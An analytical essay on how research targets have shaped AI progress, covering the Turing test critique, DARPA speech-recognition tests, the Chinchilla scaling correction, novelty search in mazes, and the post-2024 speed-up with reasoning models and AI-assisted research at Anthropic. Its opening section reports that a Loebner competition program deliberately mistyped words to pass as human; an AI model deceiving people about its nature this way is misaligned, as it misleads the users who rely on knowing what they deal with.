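*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, argued that the goal of passing the Turing test was damaging AI research. In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A program either fools the judge or doesn't, so the test can't measure partial progress. It also rewards deception. The program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human speed.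 Some judges in the same competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford compared AI to early aviation. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds, down to the feathers. Progress came when the Wright brothers stopped imitating birds and solved lift, power and steering one at a time. Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to stop imitating humans and work on mental abilities one at a time.

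But they conceded that anyone who announced the Turing test as an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. A test that few people were working toward can't have diverted much effort. Their evidence better supports the claim that the test hurt the field's reputation, since journalists were judging AI by a goal that most researchers had dropped.

The comparison with aviation is also less convincing now. Language models are first trained to imitate human writing, and this has produced systems that can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. Hayes and Ford thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers.

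### What the speech tests changed

DARPA's speech-recognition tests are a better example of a target changing a field's direction. The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, S is how many the system replaced with a wrong word, D is how many it left out, and I is how many it added. If someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show all chips in gulf", it has replaced one word and left out another. That is two errors in six words, an error rate of 33%.

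Before shared tests, teams could choose the examples they used to demonstrate their systems, which could make a system built from expert knowledge of language look very impressive. A common test removed that advantage. Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, which searched for the statistically most likely words, soon recognised about 96% of the words on a DARPA task with a vocabulary of about 1,000, when a grammar limited which words could come next.

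McCarthy complained that chess tournaments rewarded computing power instead of thought, and one could say much the same of DARPA's speech recognition tests. But the statistical approach to speech carried over to translation and eventually to language models, while exhaustive chess search carried over to very little. A target that rewards crude methods may therefore speed up a field or misdirect it, depending on whether those methods work on other problems.

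The funding slump that Quanta Magazine links to the 1987 result also had other causes, such as the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers at about the same time. Still, an accurate benchmark can slow research for a while if it shows funders that they have been paying for the wrong thing.

### A wrong recipe under the same objective

We can estimate how much progress the field lost to a mistake that labs made between 2020 and 2022, though none of the cases above comes with such an estimate.

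A lab with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied which split gives the lowest prediction loss. They advised a lab with ten times the computing power to make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, several labs built larger and larger models, with up to 530 billion parameters, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

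In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this advice. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 times for every tenfold increase in computing power. They then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
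| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA, with ten examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on four. It also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only two large models, and Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of text. But those two changes are small next to the nearly fivefold difference in the amount of training text.

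The 2020 advice went wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team measured short training runs. Training normally makes large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones toward the end, which improve it considerably. Kaplan's team planned all its runs for the same length and took readings along the way. An early reading, taken before the adjustments had shrunk, was worse than the result of a run planned to be that short. This made short runs look worse than they were, especially at small budgets, and so exaggerated how quickly the ideal model size grows with the budget. Many of the models in the study were also very small.

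By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, Gopher's limited size accounts for 0.05 of its loss and its limited training text for 0.25. By the same formula, a model that balanced the two well could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to the published data in *Chinchilla Scaling*, and their constants imply that such a model would have needed about half of Gopher's computing power.

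A waste of computing power can be converted into time. If a lab needs k times as much computing power as it should, and its computing power grows g times a year, the delay in years is

ln k / ln g

Leading labs were then increasing the computing power of their training runs by a factor of roughly 4.5 each year, so a k of 2 to 4 gives a delay of about six to eleven months. This is a substantial loss, though far less than the five to ten years Chollet blames on OpenAI, and it applies only to labs that followed the recipe closely.

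Labs were trying to lower the same prediction loss before and after the correction, so the objective played no part in the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues found the mistake by using that loss. A field can lose most of a year to a bad method even when its objective stays the same. Having a clear number to compare helped this field recover in about two years.

A graph of scores would not have revealed the waste either. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2022 would be 57.1%. Gopher beat that months early, although its developers had used at least twice as much computing power as they needed. Anyone comparing scores with forecasts would have thought the field was doing unusually well.

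The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even the corrected recipe, about 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for lowering the training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that serves millions of users also pays to run the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

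### When aiming at the goal is the problem

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a more radical idea, that aiming at a goal can itself get in the way of reaching it. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit had the most offspring. In the other, called novelty search, the networks that ended up somewhere unusual did. Lehman and Stanley scored novelty as

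ρ = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the place where the robot stopped and the μᵢ are the k nearest places where other robots had stopped. The formula ignores where the exit is.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a way out in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3, no better than choosing parents at random with no reward, which succeeded in 4. On the easier maze both methods worked, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with about 56,000 when closeness was rewarded.

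The goal misled the search because the maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot in one of them might be 30 units from the exit in a straight line but 200 units away by the only open route. Any robot that started along the correct route first had to move away from the exit, which lowered its score, so the search discarded it. Stanley and Lehman later argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that ambitious research has the same structure and that the steps toward a great discovery rarely resemble the discovery itself.

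Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment is the clearest demonstration that a reasonable-looking objective can stop progress almost completely. But the result depends on the maze, which they designed to be deceptive. A reward based on distance along the corridors would have led the robots out, so the experiment supports using a better objective as much as it supports using none.

The enclosed maze also helped novelty search a lot. The robot could stop only inside a small space, so a search for new stopping places had to reach the exit eventually. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could wander off forever, and novelty search did hardly better than the ordinary method. Language is much more like the open maze, because endless strings of words have never been written before and nearly all of them are useless. A lab using novelty search on language would have to judge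 which kinds of novelty are interesting, and that judgment would again be an objective that could be wrong.

The experiment is more relevant to how a field divides its effort than to how a lab trains a model. If every team drops ideas that don't raise this year's scores, no one will develop an idea that has to lower scores before it can raise them. Funding a few teams to pursue unusual results would be a cheap safeguard, but the maze experiment doesn't show how often progress in real research depends on such ideas.

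### The speed-up after 2024

The largest recent change of objective became visible in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Labs had started to put much more effort into rewarding models for answers that a program could check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress in three of the four measures it examined: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later scores best. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

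In a September update, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was nearly five points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The reasoning line had reached 162 points by June 2026. The other line, if continued, would have reached that score in about spring 2029.

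So a change of objective may have brought some progress forward by almost three years. That supports the critics' premise that objectives matter a great deal. But the labs made the change by concentrating on mathematics and programming problems with clear answers, the kind of target Edwin Chen complained about.

Other changes could also explain the speed-up. Labs began using more computing power to answer each question in the same few months that they expanded reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI can't separate the two effects. The dates of the speed-up also don't perfectly match the release of o1. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change in the index in April 2024, five months before o1, and the change in METR's measure in October. That analysis used older data, which Epoch AI warned were very uncertain for the period before 2023.

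The speed-up may also be limited mostly to mathematics and programming, because the three measures that show it depend heavily on them. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, shows no change of pace. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that labs haven't trained for those conditions. If so, progress sped up only on the kinds of task labs trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

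Revenue is an imperfect measure of progress, but it doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covered. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about ten times a year, became a bigger part of it relative to OpenAI, which had been growing three to four times a year.

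*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. A lab that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by reassigning half its existing chips, but it can do this only once. If this is right, the new objective gave labs several years of quick gains but won't permanently raise the rate of progress.

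### Anthropic's faster year

The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared at Anthropic by autumn 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

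METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. In informal polls, staff thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers little weight because people had replied quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

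The result depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at the same pace. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures easily checked tasks, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

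If METR is right about the cause, this result counts against the slowdown claim. Labs focused heavily on programming, a narrow and easily checked target, and the resulting models then sped up AI research in general. A target can therefore speed up progress through the research it makes possible, even if training on it doesn't immediately make a model better at anything else. Perhaps broader targets would have produced an even better research assistant, but no other lab has shown one for comparison.

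Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the choice of targets contributed to the speed-up, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, but it means the best evidence about what speeds up AI research is now secret.

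### How to measure a slowdown

Faster progress doesn't rule out waste, since a lab that doubled its speed might have tripled it with better targets. The Chinchilla experiment suggests a way to test for waste. A lab would give copies of one pretrained model to several teams with the same computing power and number of staff. It would randomly assign some teams to raise public benchmark scores and others to work from expert reviews of varied tasks. Reviewers who didn't know which model was which would then judge all of them on new tasks that no team had prepared for.

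The lab could keep training the weaker models until they caught up, then convert the extra computing power into months with the same formula. If the benchmark teams needed twice as much computing power as the others, and computing power was growing 4.5 times a year, their target would have delayed them by about half a year. If they needed no more than the others, the slowdown claim would be wrong for that stage of training. The experiment would need several teams because one might be better than another. It would also have to run long enough for the teams to invent new methods. Otherwise, like the ImageNet comparisons, it would miss any idea that a benchmark discourages people from trying.

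A lab could run a cheaper experiment by hiding public scores from half its teams for six months, then comparing how well the two groups' models do on unfamiliar work. But teams talk to each other, and some would guess their scores.

Comparing labs is easier for outsiders but much less conclusive. An outsider can subtract the improvement of labs that kept their targets from that of a lab that changed them. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, when the best model had 144.6. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6 and the best model 158.6. Meta therefore gained 19.5 points while the leading score rose by 13.9. Even if Meta also stopped chasing LMArena votes, one pair of models isn't enough to tell how much of the extra 5.6 points came from that decision, because Maverick wasn't a reasoning model and a lab that is behind can copy what the leaders have already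 worked out.

Public scores are also too imprecise to show any but a very large effect. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a sudden doubling of the pace within two or three months. But a lab that a bad target made 10% slower than its rivals would fall behind by only 1.4 points a year at the current rate. A leading model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the gap would take more than two years to exceed that uncertainty.
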